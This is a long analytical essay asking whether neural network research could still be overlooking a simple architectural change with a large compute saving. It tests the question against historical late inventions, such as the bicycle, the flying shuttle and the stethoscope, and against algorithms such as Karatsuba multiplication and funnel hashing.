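# Simple Inventions Found Late, and Whether Neural Network Research Has Missed One

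## The claim that crowded research leaves nothing simple to find

A late invention is a device or method that came into use long after people had the materials, the knowledge and the need for it. The bicycle is the standard example. Among algorithms, it is the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of splitting a signal into its frequencies that mathematicians worked out more than once before engineers took it up. Such cases raise the question of whether neural network research could still be missing a simple change with a very large gain. A common answer is that it could not, because the field is crowded. Many people look for the same kind of improvement and are rewarded for finding it, so somebody would have found the change by now.

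### What an architecture is, and why a sudden gain would matter

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic, and its results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the program works through examples, measures its error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Before training starts, people choose the network's architecture, which is the operations it applies, their order, and the connections between them. Most large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, use an architecture from 2017 called the transformer.

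The residual connection shows how small a change to an architecture can be. In a plain network, a layer receives numbers x from the layer before it and passes on f(x), the result of its own computation. With a residual connection it passes on x + f(x), which takes one extra addition in a single line of code. The addition helps during training, when the error signal travels backwards through the layers and each layer multiplies it by its own derivative. In the simplest case, each layer has one number and every derivative is 0.9. After 50 layers 0.9⁵⁰ of the signal is left, about half of one per cent, and the earliest layers hardly learn. The extra x turns each factor into 1 + f′(x), so the signal gets through even where f′(x) is close to zero. This made it practical to train networks of a hundred layers or more.

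A natural measure of such a change is its compute saving, the factor by which it reduces the training computation needed to reach the same result. Here, a saving of at least ten times counts as large, and one of two to ten times as moderate.

By a rough calculation, a thousandfold saving would put the computation needed to train GPT-4 within a hobbyist's reach. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), an essay by a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, cites an estimate that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a decimal number). A commenter under the essay put the price of 3 × 10²³ FLOP at about $200,000. At that rate, GPT-4's training computation would cost about $13 million. A tenfold saving would cut that to $1.3 million, and a thousandfold saving to about $13,000.

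Forecasters mostly extend trends in spending, computation and test scores, which would not predict a large improvement that arrives in one step. After such an improvement, a laboratory could train as if it had ten times the hardware without increasing its budget. Governments that hope to regulate AI by monitoring the biggest data centres would find this less effective. Byrnes expects that after the change he has in mind, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train the most dangerous systems. He concludes that safety researchers have to do their work while the new method still looks irrelevant, because little time would remain afterwards.

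### The claim in premises

The argument that no such surprise is waiting has three premises and a conclusion:

- Many skilled people are searching for better architectures.
- A simple idea is cheap to try.
- Whoever finds a large improvement gains money and reputation.
- Therefore, if a simple large improvement existed, somebody would already have found it.

Byrnes, who rejects the conclusion, associates it with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher known for arguing that AI progress will be fairly smooth.

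*The Low-Hanging Fruit Argument* (Alexander, 2022) illustrates the reasoning with foragers who set up a camp. They strip the nearest ground first and walk a little further each day, so the bare area around the camp widens. If we assume each forager clears the same area every day, the bare area grows in proportion to the total number of forager-days, and its radius grows with the square root of that total. Doubling the radius therefore takes four times as much total work. By this reasoning, a simple change to an architecture should lie close to the camp, where many people have already looked.

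*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) builds an economic model from a similar image. Economists often represent knowledge by one number, the stock of ideas, but this model tracks low-hanging and high-hanging ideas separately. The claim about crowded fields concerns only the low-hanging ones, so it could be true however many high-hanging ideas remain.

The picture fits only if distance from the camp stands for how hard an idea is to find, and an idea can be simple to state but hard to find. Suppose a designer has 100 possible operations and a change consists of any three of them in sequence. That makes a million variants, all of them simple. Each takes little work to try, but nobody will try all million, so the designer needs some reason to choose one over another.

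Quick experiments can also mislead. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that transformers do not beat convolutional networks, an older design for images, until the task is difficult enough. A researcher who tested transformers only on an easy task would have rejected them. And faster chips and larger datasets can make an idea useful that was worthless five years before, so even a crowded field can still have simple ideas left to find.

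Adam Mastroianni (2022), in *Ideas aren't getting harder to find*, disputes the feeling that the easy discoveries are gone. He starts from a research assistant who feared they were, and from psychology's enviable old findings, such as that people prefer their own team. Those findings look easy, but it is hard to judge how easy they were to think of now that everybody knows them.

### Byrnes's undiscovered core

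People who doubt the claim usually cite counterexamples. Besides the bicycle and the fast Fourier transform, Byrnes lists wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo bat" that baseball players took up in 2025, and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. But he concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier are "rather rare" in technologies with extreme profit potential.

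He is rightly unsure about the nuclear case. Physicists could not have built a chain reaction before they understood the nucleus, so the wait was short if one counts from when they had that knowledge. He answers that some missing piece of understanding may be holding up AI in the same way. That may be so, but it is a different thesis, because an idea that depends on unknown science is not one that researchers have overlooked.

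Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack and nobody has yet discovered. His main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which he takes to be one more or less uniform learning algorithm repeated across some 100 million units of about six layers each. The design has to fit into a rather small genome, and evolution had little time to alter it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet humans went on to invent farming and computers. He guesses that a machine built on the same principles would need a thousandth of the training computation that developers used for LLMs in 2022, perhaps one gaming graphics card's worth.

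Byrnes also points out that different learning methods turn computation into performance at different rates. In a 2020 study of scaling, the curves for transformers differ from those for LSTMs, an older design that reads text one item at a time. He expects the new method to need at most about 30 person-years of work to go from first doing anything impressive to outperforming people at essentially everything.

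His mathematical example is the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that carries a million-dollar prize. Nobody has proved it, but the proof may still turn out to be elegant. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from a long search that the answer must be complicated, though it gives no reason to expect a simple one.

One reader replied that neuroscience is "a pretty old field" and has not found the brain's core algorithm, "if that's even a thing". The reader thinks only the success of LLMs makes people expect powerful AI soon, and that anyone who thinks LLMs will stall has no compelling reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years. Byrnes himself reports that decades of work and billions of dollars have produced dozens of incompatible theories of what the layers of the cortex do. A long fruitless search should lower confidence that an easily found answer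 exists, by an amount that depends on how good the searchers' chances were each year.

The commenter who supplied the prices argued that those chances were poor until recently, estimating that a brain computes roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime and that researchers have only just become able to afford experiments on that scale. Even so, on these grounds alone, the commenter put the probability of human-level AI within ten years at no more than about 25 per cent.

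In a different reply, a reader noted that several rivals to the transformer, among them RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, perform about as well as it does but not substantially better. The reader inferred that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. This is the best evidence in the exchange for the claim about crowded fields, because it comes directly from architecture research. It would be weaker if the rivals had all inherited the same limitation from their shared training method.

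A reader raised the strongest objection to the argument that brains point to a single missing idea. Natural selection works by small changes, each useful by itself, so the reader argued that the brain's algorithm is probably a collection of separate innovations, and picked 20 as an arbitrary number. If Byrnes is right about the thousandfold saving and all 20 contribute equally, each contributes a factor of about 1.4, which is too small to count as even a moderate improvement. The reader added that one innovation might provide most of the value, in which case a large one could remain.

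Byrnes gave a different answer to the general worry about gradual progress. He said that the parts do nothing impressive until nearly all are in place. If he is right, researchers who tried one part alone would not have seen a large gain. The brain is therefore good evidence that better learning algorithms are possible, but much weaker evidence that a simple change to present networks would yield a tenfold saving.

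### Alexander on new paradigms

Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, responds to people who dismiss the risks of AI because they think LLMs will never reach human-level generality and the field needs a "new paradigm" first. He accepts this premise for the sake of argument and estimates how long the wait would be using Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted some time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so the next advance of that size should take about nine more years. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, so an advance as big as that should take sixteen. He gives a 25 per cent chance of the first arriving within three years and the same chance of the second arriving within five.

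His figures fit the formula t / (s + t) for the chance of another advance within t years, where s is the number of years since the last one. With s = 9, the chance is one tenth within one year, one quarter within three, and one half within nine.

The formula is crude because it uses only a single past interval and ignores who is searching and how. Its probability also approaches 1 as t grows, so it assumes that another paradigm exists, which is the question at issue. And an advance as important as the transformer need not be simple.

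Alexander considers the objection that follows from his forager analogy, that each discovery should be harder than the last. He replies that fields also gain researchers, which in practice has kept the time between advances about constant, and that AI has gained researchers faster than any earlier science.

Alexander also gives a reason to doubt that many people are searching. He argues that as long as larger LLMs keep giving better results, the leading companies have no need for a new paradigm and will not risk pursuing one. If scaling stalls, he expects them to spend a few months trying the proposals they already have and then continue from where they stopped. He therefore recommends extrapolating current progress even if LLMs are a dead end, whereas Byrnes expects the trend to break. If Alexander is right about the companies, the field is crowded, but most researchers are refining what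 already works.

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes several researchers who left leading companies to look for alternatives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find", with a gain as big as that of transformers over LSTMs. Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quoted the remark as vindication of his long-standing criticism of LLMs. Altman's remark is an informed guess, but he has money at stake and did not claim to have found the architecture.

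### From a story to a frequency

Neither the premises nor the cases can settle the dispute, because it is about how often something happens. In statistics, a reference class is the set of past cases from which we take the frequency of an outcome to apply to a new case. The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in that whole set, including forgotten cases.

Suppose a traveller worries that an airline will lose her suitcase because it has lost three of her friends' suitcases. Last year the airline carried 10,000 bags on her route and lost 60, so her reference class is the 10,000 bags and the base rate is 0.6 per cent. Her friends' losses show only that the rate is above zero. If she has a tight connection, a narrower class might be better. Suppose 1,000 of those bags had tight connections and the airline lost 40 of them, or 4 per cent. Using the narrower class raises her estimated risk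 nearly sevenfold, and she has to justify that choice before she uses the number.

Wheeled suitcases are the same kind of evidence as the three friends in the airline example. One late invention is enough to refute the claim that people never overlook a simple and valuable idea, but it doesn't show how often they do. Byrnes's handful of examples might come from twenty simple inventions or twenty thousand, and he does not say which. Defenders of the claim about crowded research are no better off until they can show that crowded fields seldom miss things, which is hard because nobody can list the ideas that everyone is still missing.

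To turn stories into an estimate, we start with a single device and work out when people could first have built a useful version and whether the delay was really long. We then do the same for algorithms, since they require hardly any materials. Next, we take a sample of inventions, chosen by a rule that does not favour the memorable ones, and measure how long each could have been made before it was and how large the gain was when it arrived. Cases in which several people found the same thing independently help us estimate how many ideas nobody has found yet. We then look only at crowded fields with a clear score, and after that at the simple changes researchers have made to neural networks, with their dates. From the frequencies in these cases, we estimate the probability that a simple, large improvement is still missing.

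## Deciding whether a simple device was really late

To measure how late a device was, a historian needs to know when it became feasible and when the first useful version appeared. A patent or a catalogue often gives a good date for the first useful version. The feasible date, when the materials, knowledge and demand were all present, is open to argument, and popular stories about late inventions tend to put it far too early. The usual story about wheeled suitcases, for example, starts from the invention of the wheel.

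The economist Alex Tabarrok calls such inventions "ideas behind their time", a phrase from a blog post he wrote in 2010. In a later post on the same blog, Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time*, he contrasts them with ideas ahead of their time, like da Vinci's helicopter, and ideas of their time, like calculus and the telephone, which several people found at once. One of his examples of an idea behind its time is the randomised clinical trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance. In a passage reproduced in Innovations for Poverty Action's *RCTs* (2010), he wrote that Aristotle or one of his students could have proposed it. He now adds that some ideas turn out on closer study not to have been late, because they depended on something that did not yet exist, and that it is rare that people could have had a good idea much earlier.

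### Crawford's gates

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, starts counting an invention's delay only once two conditions are met. He sets them out in *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, an essay for his newsletter Roots of Progress. The first is technical possibility. The science, components, materials and manufacturing techniques must all exist, so nobody could have built a useful aeroplane before the internal combustion engine. The second is a market, meaning that somebody will pay a price at which a maker can supply the invention.

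Crawford also requires an invention to solve "the whole problem". Early threshing machines broke down too often to help a farmer, and early light bulbs burned out too quickly, so he treats both as interesting prototypes. Under this rule, the wait starts when somebody could have made a version good enough to use and ends when somebody first made one, which is later than the first demonstration.

Even with both gates open, Crawford expects a delay, because somebody has to get the idea, find time and money to pursue it, and fail a few times. How long this takes depends on how many people are inventing, how quickly they hear of each other's work, how big the market is, and whether society disapproves. He therefore considers a wait of many years normal for a recent invention, several decades normal in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and centuries normal before that. He sees nothing odd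 in the gap of more than 50 years between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's much better one.

These norms are Crawford's impressions, and real waits would vary widely around them. Suppose the yearly discovery rate, the chance that someone finds a given undiscovered feasible idea in any one year, is one in 30. The average wait is then 30 years. The chance that an idea is still undiscovered after 90 years is (29/30)⁹⁰, or about 5 per cent, so about 50 of 1,000 such ideas would wait that long by chance. The five devices below all came into use after 1700, when a wait of several decades was normal. A device counts as late here if its wait was longer than 100 years.

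One reader objected that Crawford could explain any delay by pointing to social context or cultural restrictions, which made his model "not really falsifiable". Crawford had written in the essay, as a point in the model's favour, that he could not immediately think of a gap it failed to explain. The objection is serious because anyone who chooses the feasible date after looking up the date of the invention can always make the two dates match.

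A partial remedy is to check each explanation against evidence other than the delay itself. If a missing part held a device back, the device should have appeared soon after the part did. If demand was too weak, there should be earlier versions that sold badly. An obstacle that was still there when the device succeeded cannot be the whole explanation.

### The bicycle

The naive feasible date for the bicycle is Roman times or earlier, since the Romans had wheels, carpenters and water mills. Crawford (2019) asked why neither the Romans nor the clockmakers of the 1300s had built one.

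The word "bicycle" covers very different machines. In 1817 Karl von Drais, a forest official in Baden, built a "running machine" with two wooden wheels, iron tyres and no pedals. He sat on it, pushed along the ground with his feet, and reached 12 miles an hour. By the 1860s, French machines had pedals fixed directly to the front wheel. Each turn of the pedals turned the wheel once, so a larger wheel took the rider further per turn. By about 1870 this had led to the penny-farthing, whose rider sat high above a huge front wheel and pitched forward if it stopped suddenly. A chain makes the huge wheel unnecessary because it can turn a smaller wheel several times for each turn of the pedals. A half-metre wheel turned three times covers about 4.7 metres, the same distance as a 1.5-metre wheel turned once. John Starley produced the first commercially successful chain-driven bicycle in 1885, and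 John Dunlop introduced air-filled tyres in 1888.

The chain-driven bicycle probably became feasible around 1870. By then makers had metal frames, wire-spoked wheels and solid rubber tyres, and inventors were soon trying to separate the pedals from the wheel. Crawford thinks it plausible that light, accurate chains at an acceptable price depended on nineteenth-century metalworking. Counting from 1870, the wait was about 15 years, but there was no wait if the bicycle also needed Dunlop's pneumatic tyres.

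It is harder to say whether the running machine came late. Friction is a better candidate for what held it back than bad roads or horses. Roots of Progress, in its list of inventions that seem to have come late, notes that even Drais's wooden prototype apparently had brass bearings, and that commenters wanted Crawford to give manufacturing more weight. Bad roads can't explain the delay, because roads improved only after bicycles became common, partly because cyclists demanded it. Horses don't explain it either, since a horse cost more to buy and keep. It is also unclear whether the running machine solved the whole problem, because it was a craze in 1818 and 1819 and then faded after it injured people and annoyed pedestrians.

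The delay in trying two wheels remains unexplained. People had been designing human-powered vehicles since the early 1400s, when the Venetian engineer Giovanni Fontana described a four-wheeled carriage driven by a loop of rope. In 1696 the French mathematician Jacques Ozanam posed the problem in a book of puzzles and included another inventor's solution, a four-wheeled carriage for two. Several people built such carriages, which were presumably too heavy to be practical. Drais himself started with four wheels in 1813, and his two-wheeled running machine came 121 years after Ozanam's book. Some of Crawford's readers suggested that nobody expected two wheels to balance, but he finds this unconvincing because people had long balanced on canoes and horses. People who wanted a solution kept copying the wrong model, which shows how a search could miss a simple idea, although this search involved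 only a handful of inventors over four centuries.

### Naval flag signals

A fleet at sea can pass orders by hoisting flags whose meanings the other ships look up in a book. This method needs only cloth, rope and an agreed code, so the naive feasible date is ancient. In the second century BC the Greek historian Polybius described a code that used ten torches. One to five torches raised on the left gave the row in a table of letters, and one to five on the right gave the column, so the code could signal any of 25 letters.

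Fleets were slow to use this principle. Naval Gazing's *Signalling Part 1* (2019) reports that in the mid-seventeenth century the English commander Robert Blake hoisted five flags from five places on his ship, which gave him 25 signals. By 1780 the navy was using 50 flags for 330 signals, and many of the flags were hard to tell apart. Admiral Richard Howe had written a signal book in 1776 with only 21 flags. Each flag stood for a number, and a combination of flags directed the reader to a page and a line. With ten digits, a hoist of three flags can show 10³, or 1,000, numbers. Captain Home Popham's flag code, which he published in 1801, began with roughly 1,000 words, according to History in the Margins' *England Expects That Every Man Will Do His Duty*.

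This wait surprised Crawford until he read an essay by the economic historian Anton Howes and concluded that captains needed telescopes to make out distant flags. The telescope dates from 1608, so the wait would start in the seventeenth century.

But in *Or, Why wasn't the Telegraph Invented Earlier?* Howes says he is "not convinced" that the lack of telescopes was the key constraint. English officers had telescopes by the 1670s and still used flags mainly to call captains aboard the admiral's ship. French officers introduced more flexible codes in the 1740s, more than 130 years after the telescope was invented, which is too long a gap for the telescope to have been the missing part. Many uses of signalling did not need a telescope. In the 1660s, a traveller in Cornwall saw a lookout on a scaffold signalling with feathers to direct the fishing boats below towards shoals of pilchards.

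A change in demand fits the dates better. The Naval Gazing history says that early sea tactics were too simple to require elaborate signals. The need grew as Blake and his successors developed the line of battle, in which warships fight in single file and have to turn together. That moves the feasible date to about the 1650s, roughly 90 years before the French codes and 120 before Howe's numbered flags. By the 100-year rule, the invention was late only if Howe's flags, rather than the French codes, count as the first useful version.

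The idea also existed in that period. The natural philosopher John Wilkins suggested an improved version of Polybius's code in the 1640s, and in 1684 the scientist Robert Hooke proposed to the Royal Society an alphabet of large wooden signs to be read by telescope. Apparently nobody built either. Howes blames a shortage of inventors, especially those working on communication. The customers may have mattered as much, since each British admiral supplied his own code until 1799 and nobody had to agree on a better one.

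### The wheeled suitcase

American inventors patented trunks with wheels in the first half of the nineteenth century, according to Chris Cascio, a curator of patent models, in Hagley's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase* (2024). He rejects the popular story that people walked on the Moon before anyone thought of putting wheels on luggage. In 1867 Louis Ransom, a painter, patented a cylindrical trunk that its owner could roll along the ground. The website Retrowow found patents for a wheeled suitcase from 1921 and one with folding wheels from 1929, but no evidence that anyone sold either. Smithsonian magazine's *The History of the Humble Suitcase* mentions a wheeled trunk from 1887 and a wheeled suitcase from 1945 that did not catch on.

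People repeatedly had the idea of a wheeled suitcase, but travellers did not want one. Wealthy travellers had servants, railway porters and hotel staff to carry their bags. Then air travel grew, from 17 million passengers in 1949 to 172 million in 1969, and larger terminals meant long walks. Bernard Sadow, who worked for a luggage company, took casters from a piece of furniture and fixed them to a suitcase. In his 1972 patent, he gave those walks as the reason for his invention.

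A reasonable feasible date is therefore about 1960, and Sadow's invention came about 12 years later. Demand passes the test as an explanation for the delay because earlier versions failed and success came soon after conditions changed. Cascio also mentions the belief that a man should carry his own bags, which weakened as more women travelled alone.

The later history of the suitcase is more puzzling. Sadow's bag was top-heavy and hard to turn. In 1987, according to Smithsonian magazine, an airline pilot named Robert Plath moved the wheels to the short side and added a telescoping handle. It took about 15 more years to find this much better arrangement of the same few parts, although wheeled bags were already on sale and manufacturers had a reason to improve them. That delay is far too short to count as late by the 100-year rule. But it is closer to what might happen in neural network research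 than the story about the Moon, since people were already working on the product. Crawford would probably not be impressed by this example, because he calls wheeled luggage a niche that needs no special explanation.

### The flying shuttle

Weaving crosses two sets of threads. The weaver lifts every other lengthwise thread and passes a shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, through the gap from one hand to the other. In 1733 John Kay put a wooden box at each side of the loom to catch the shuttle, and attached a string with a small handle so that the weaver could send the shuttle across quickly with a jerk.

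The flying shuttle is Howes's favourite example in *Is Innovation in Human Nature?*. He quotes the inventor Bennet Woodcroft, who wrote that millions of skilled workmen had woven for more than 5,000 years without anyone speeding up this step. Kay added some wood and string, and needed no new science. The naive count of the wait starts 5,000 years ago, but the audit moves the start to the Middle Ages at the latest. By then wool was England's main industry, and demand for faster weaving should have been large. The remaining wait is several centuries, the longest of the five.

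The best rival explanation is taboo. By Howes's own account, the shuttle was technically illegal because it saved labour, competitors copied it without paying, and angry weavers drove Kay to France. A weaver who thought of the shuttle in 1600 could have expected the same treatment and may have kept quiet. But the hostility was still there in 1733, so it cannot explain why the shuttle appeared when it did. At most, the hostility made it less likely in any given year that someone would bring the shuttle into use.

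Howes thinks people usually fail to innovate because "it never occurs to them to do so". He once attended a conference where the name tags kept flipping over and hiding the names, and only one of several hundred people had written their name on both sides. The story shows that people put up with small nuisances, although a slow weaver lost income, unlike someone with a flipped name tag.

A commenter under Howes's essay cited a British survey in which only 6 per cent of people had modified or invented a product in the previous three years. But even if weavers were 100 times less inventive than modern Britons, a million of them would include 600 tinkerers in any three-year period. So the shuttle may have been harder to think of than it looks, or earlier versions may have left no record. Howes also doesn't check whether older looms could have taken the repeated blows of a fast shuttle. The flying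 shuttle was probably invented late, but the case relies heavily on Howes's account, and he is using the shuttle to prove a point.

### The stethoscope

Doctors had put their ears to patients' chests since the time of Hippocrates, according to *The curious history of the first stethoscope* in Contemporary Pediatrics. In 1816 the French physician René Laennec rolled some paper into a cylinder, held one end over a patient's heart, and heard it much more clearly than with his bare ear. His own description is reprinted in *Before cardiac MRI* (2007). He later made the tube from wood. If a roll of paper was enough, the stethoscope could have been invented more than 2,000 years earlier. Brian Potter's survey of inventions, which Tabarrok discusses, lists it among those that came longest after they were possible.

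The medical historian Jacalyn Duffin (1989), in *The Cardiology of R. T. H. Laennec*, gives a reason to date the need much later. In 1800 most doctors defined a disease as a set of symptoms, so they made a diagnosis by describing and naming the symptoms. A nearly separate science, based on dissection, studied damage to the organs. Critics doubted that this science could help at the bedside, arguing that the damage might be an effect of death itself, that nobody could detect it in a living patient, and that no treatment could reverse it. So a doctor who heard a strange sound in the chest would have learned nothing he could use.

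This was changing by 1806, when Jean-Nicolas Corvisart, Laennec's teacher, published a book that linked bedside signs to heart damage. He tapped on patients' chests to judge the heart's size and felt for vibrations with his fingers. If we take 1800 as the feasible date, the wait was about 16 years. Laennec published his treatise in 1819, and stethoscopes were "soon an indispensable tool", according to the Linda Hall Library. This quick reception supports Duffin's explanation.

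Doctors may have lacked interest in damaged organs because they lacked the stethoscope, in which case a paper tube in 1700 might have created its own demand. One objection to looking for damaged organs was that nobody could detect the damage before death, and the stethoscope removed that objection. Duffin herself writes that it cleared the way for the new idea of disease. But a simple method did not automatically change practice. Friedrich Kreysig's large 1814 work on heart disease ignored tapping on the chest, although Corvisart had promoted it. Lack of demand is a good explanation for the delay, but it doesn't show that nobody could have used a stethoscope earlier, since doctors who pressed an ear to the chest evidently wanted to hear something.

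### Reasons for waiting

The most common obstacle in these histories is that the device is of little use without something else that isn't available yet. The chain-driven bicycle needed cheap, accurate metal parts. The stethoscope needed a theory of what the sounds meant. Sometimes two inventions each need the other first, like chariots and roads, and both can be delayed for a long time even though neither is difficult.

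Porters carried travelers' luggage, which helped keep the market for wheeled suitcases small and held back the invention. Crude solutions often do most of the job, which reduces what people will pay for better ones. Poverty also limits demand, because people with no spare food or money cannot risk much on an untried method, even if it would leave them better off in the long run.

Disapproval probably delayed the flying shuttle further. It reduces the reward for inventing something, and it can also lead an inventor to keep an invention private, so that historians may not find it.

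A device can seem late because it was invented earlier but kept secret or forgotten. None of the five is a clear case of secrecy. Howes describes a signalling lamp that Franz Kessler designed in 1616, a burning torch in a barrel with a shutter for sending a code in flashes. Kessler published the design, but people seem to have largely forgotten it until the 1860s. Patent holders can also delay improvements by blocking other makers. One of Crawford's readers cited such an argument about the steam engine.

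Only the last reason, that nobody thought of it, supports the claim that searchers overlook simple things. Part of the difficulty is noticing that there is a question, since someone who has never seen rope does not feel the lack of it. Howes's best example is the heliograph, a mirror that sends messages by flashing sunlight. People could see the flashes up to 80 kilometres away without a telescope. Mirrors had existed for thousands of years, but the heliograph grew out of a surveying instrument that the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss built in 1821. If Howes is right, hardly anyone was working on the problem.

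Weavers mostly used the loom as they found it, so their example shows what happens when few people search. The carriage builders were searching and still missed the answer, as researchers in a crowded field would if they all copied the same design. Only the carriage builders are evidence against the argument that somebody would have found a simple improvement to neural networks by now.

### A coding sheet

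Cases like these can be compared by answering the same questions about each one on a coding sheet. A device is simple if a few sentences can describe it and a competent practitioner could use it once told. It is feasible from the audited date, which has to be set without reference to the eventual invention. It is wanted if people would have paid for a useful version, and searched for if several people were trying to solve the same problem. The improvement is large if the device was at least ten times better than what people used before, on the measure they cared about.

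The "large" column is the hardest to fill in. Drais's 12 miles an hour was only about twice the speed of a human-powered carriage that a London journal reported in 1774. Popham's first code had 40 times as many entries as Blake's, but a fleet's effectiveness did not increase by the same factor. Howes describes the flying shuttle's effect on productivity as radical without giving a factor. No device in the table has a clear yes in every column, and no one is known to have searched for the flying shuttle, which took the longest to be invented.

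| Device | Simple | Feasible date and wait | Wanted | Searched for | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running machine, 1817 | Yes | Perhaps 1696; 121 years, less if bearings were the obstacle | Briefly | Yes, by a few people | No |
| Chain-driven bicycle, 1885 | No, it needed precise parts | About 1870; 15 years | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Numbered naval flags, 1776 | Yes | 1650s; about 120 years | Yes, once fleets fought in line | By a few people | Unknown |
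| Wheeled suitcase, 1972 | Yes | About 1960; 12 years | Yes, once airports had grown | Yes | No |
| Flying shuttle, 1733 | Yes | Middle Ages; several centuries | Yes, competitors copied it | No sign of it | Possibly |
| Stethoscope, 1816 | Yes | About 1800; 16 years | Yes, once doctors looked for damaged organs | Partly | Unknown |

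## Algorithms that were missed, lost or found several times

Most of the devices above waited for something outside the inventor's control, such as accurate chains or bigger airports. An algorithm, a step-by-step method of calculation, only needs somebody to think of it and write it down, so algorithms should be a cleaner test of whether people overlook simple ideas.

A faster algorithm may have to wait for computers, because fast methods usually save a great deal only on large problems, which nobody could attempt by hand. Cooley (1987), in *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, recalled that by 1965 people had used fast electronic computers for only about 12 years. So 1953 is a reasonable feasibility date for methods that are useful only on large problems. Waits also shortened in the twentieth century, so an algorithm counts as late here if it took more than 20 years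 after becoming feasible.

An idea is missing if nobody has found it, and lost if somebody has but the people who need it do not know about it. They go without it in both cases, but they could recover a lost idea by reading. When several people find the same idea independently, it was evidently within reach, and they were not reading each other's work.

### Multiplying long numbers

Children learn to multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² single-digit multiplications. The method is at least about 4,000 years old, according to *Multiplication is easier than you might think*. In 1960 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov told a seminar in Moscow that he believed no method could do fundamentally better. He felt that somebody would already have found a shortcut after thousands of years, according to The Conversation's *Multiplication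 of two numbers is easy, right?*. People who think there is nothing simple left to find in neural network research use the same reasoning.

Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, proved him wrong within a week, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. His trick is easiest to see in a small example, such as 23 × 41. The school method needs four products:

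- 2 × 4 = 8, which counts as hundreds
- 2 × 1 = 2 and 3 × 4 = 12, which count as tens
- 3 × 1 = 3, which counts as ones

23 × 41 is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. Karatsuba noticed that we need only the sum of the two middle products, 2 × 1 = 2 and 3 × 4 = 12, which is 14. If we add the digits of each number and multiply the results, we get (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25, which is the total of all four products. Subtracting the other two products, 2 × 4 = 8 and 3 × 1 = 3, leaves 14, so we need three multiplications instead of four. In letters, with a and b for the digits of one number and c and d for the digits of the other, ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

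With two-digit numbers the extra adding and subtracting costs more than the saved product is worth. But a, b, c and d can also be the halves of long numbers, and then the same trick works on each of the three smaller products. A number of 1,024 digits reaches single digits after ten halvings. At each halving the school method turns one product into four, which gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 digit products. Karatsuba's method turns one into three, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049, nearly 18 times fewer. (This ignores the extra digit that some of the sums have.)

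Real programs gain much less, because they also have to do the additions and keep track of the pieces. Scientific American reports that the programming language Python switches to Karatsuba's method only at about 630 decimal digits. If the two methods take equal time at that length, each further doubling of the length multiplies the advantage of Karatsuba's method by 4/3. A tenfold saving then takes eight doublings, or numbers of about 160,000 digits. A 2,048-bit encryption key, a common size, has only 617 digits.

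Nobody multiplies 600-digit numbers by hand, so the wait for a faster method is better counted as the seven years from 1953 to 1960 than as 4,000 years. Even seven years may be too long, since few people in the 1950s probably needed to multiply such large numbers. The title of Karatsuba and Ofman (1962), *Multiplication of many-digital numbers by automatic computers*, refers to computers. According to Scientific American, Kolmogorov wrote the paper himself, and Karatsuba learned of it when the reprints arrived in the post.

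Scientific American also claims that mathematicians had suspected since antiquity that the school method of multiplication was the fastest possible. This is hard to believe, because people only recently began asking how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem. Millions of people had multiplied, but very few had looked for a better way to do it. Kolmogorov mistook thousands of years of use for thousands of years of searching, and once a capable student took the question seriously, he found a faster method within a week.

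The Conversation calls Kolmogorov's reasoning an "argument from ignorance". That is a little harsh, since a long search that fails is some evidence that there is nothing to find. But people who believe a search is hopeless don't start one, which makes the absence of a discovery weaker evidence.

Mathematicians widely suspect, but have not proved, that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least about n × log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached that figure in 2019 with a method that is faster than others only for numbers too long to be of any practical use.

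### Nearly full hash tables

A hash table stores items so that a program can find one without looking through them all. The program uses each item's key, such as a customer's name, to calculate an apparently random order in which to try the table's numbered slots. It puts the item into a free slot and later finds it by trying the slots in the same order. Programmers call each try a probe.

The last items added to a hash table are slow to place. If one slot in 1,024 is free, each probe has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it, so the next item needs about 1,024 probes. The average across all items is only about seven, because most of them went in while the table was emptier. In 1972 Jeffrey Ullman conjectured that no greedy method, one that always takes the first free slot it finds, could have a substantially better average. Andrew Yao proved this in 1985 and conjectured that greedy methods could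 not do much better on the last item either.

Forty years later, *Optimal Bounds for Open Addressing Without Reordering* (Farach-Colton, Krapivin and Kuszmaul, 2025) disproved this second conjecture. Yao's theorem about the average still holds.

Their greedy method, funnel hashing, divides the table into areas, each about three quarters the size of the one before, and each area into small blocks. The program assigns a new item one block in the largest area and checks the slots there. If they are all full, it tries one block in the next area, and so on. The large areas end up almost full, but the program checks at most one block in each. The few items that don't fit go into a small reserve, which stays fairly empty. If δ is the fraction of slots still free, the number of probes for the last item grows with the square of log(1/δ), whereas Yao expected it to grow with 1/δ.

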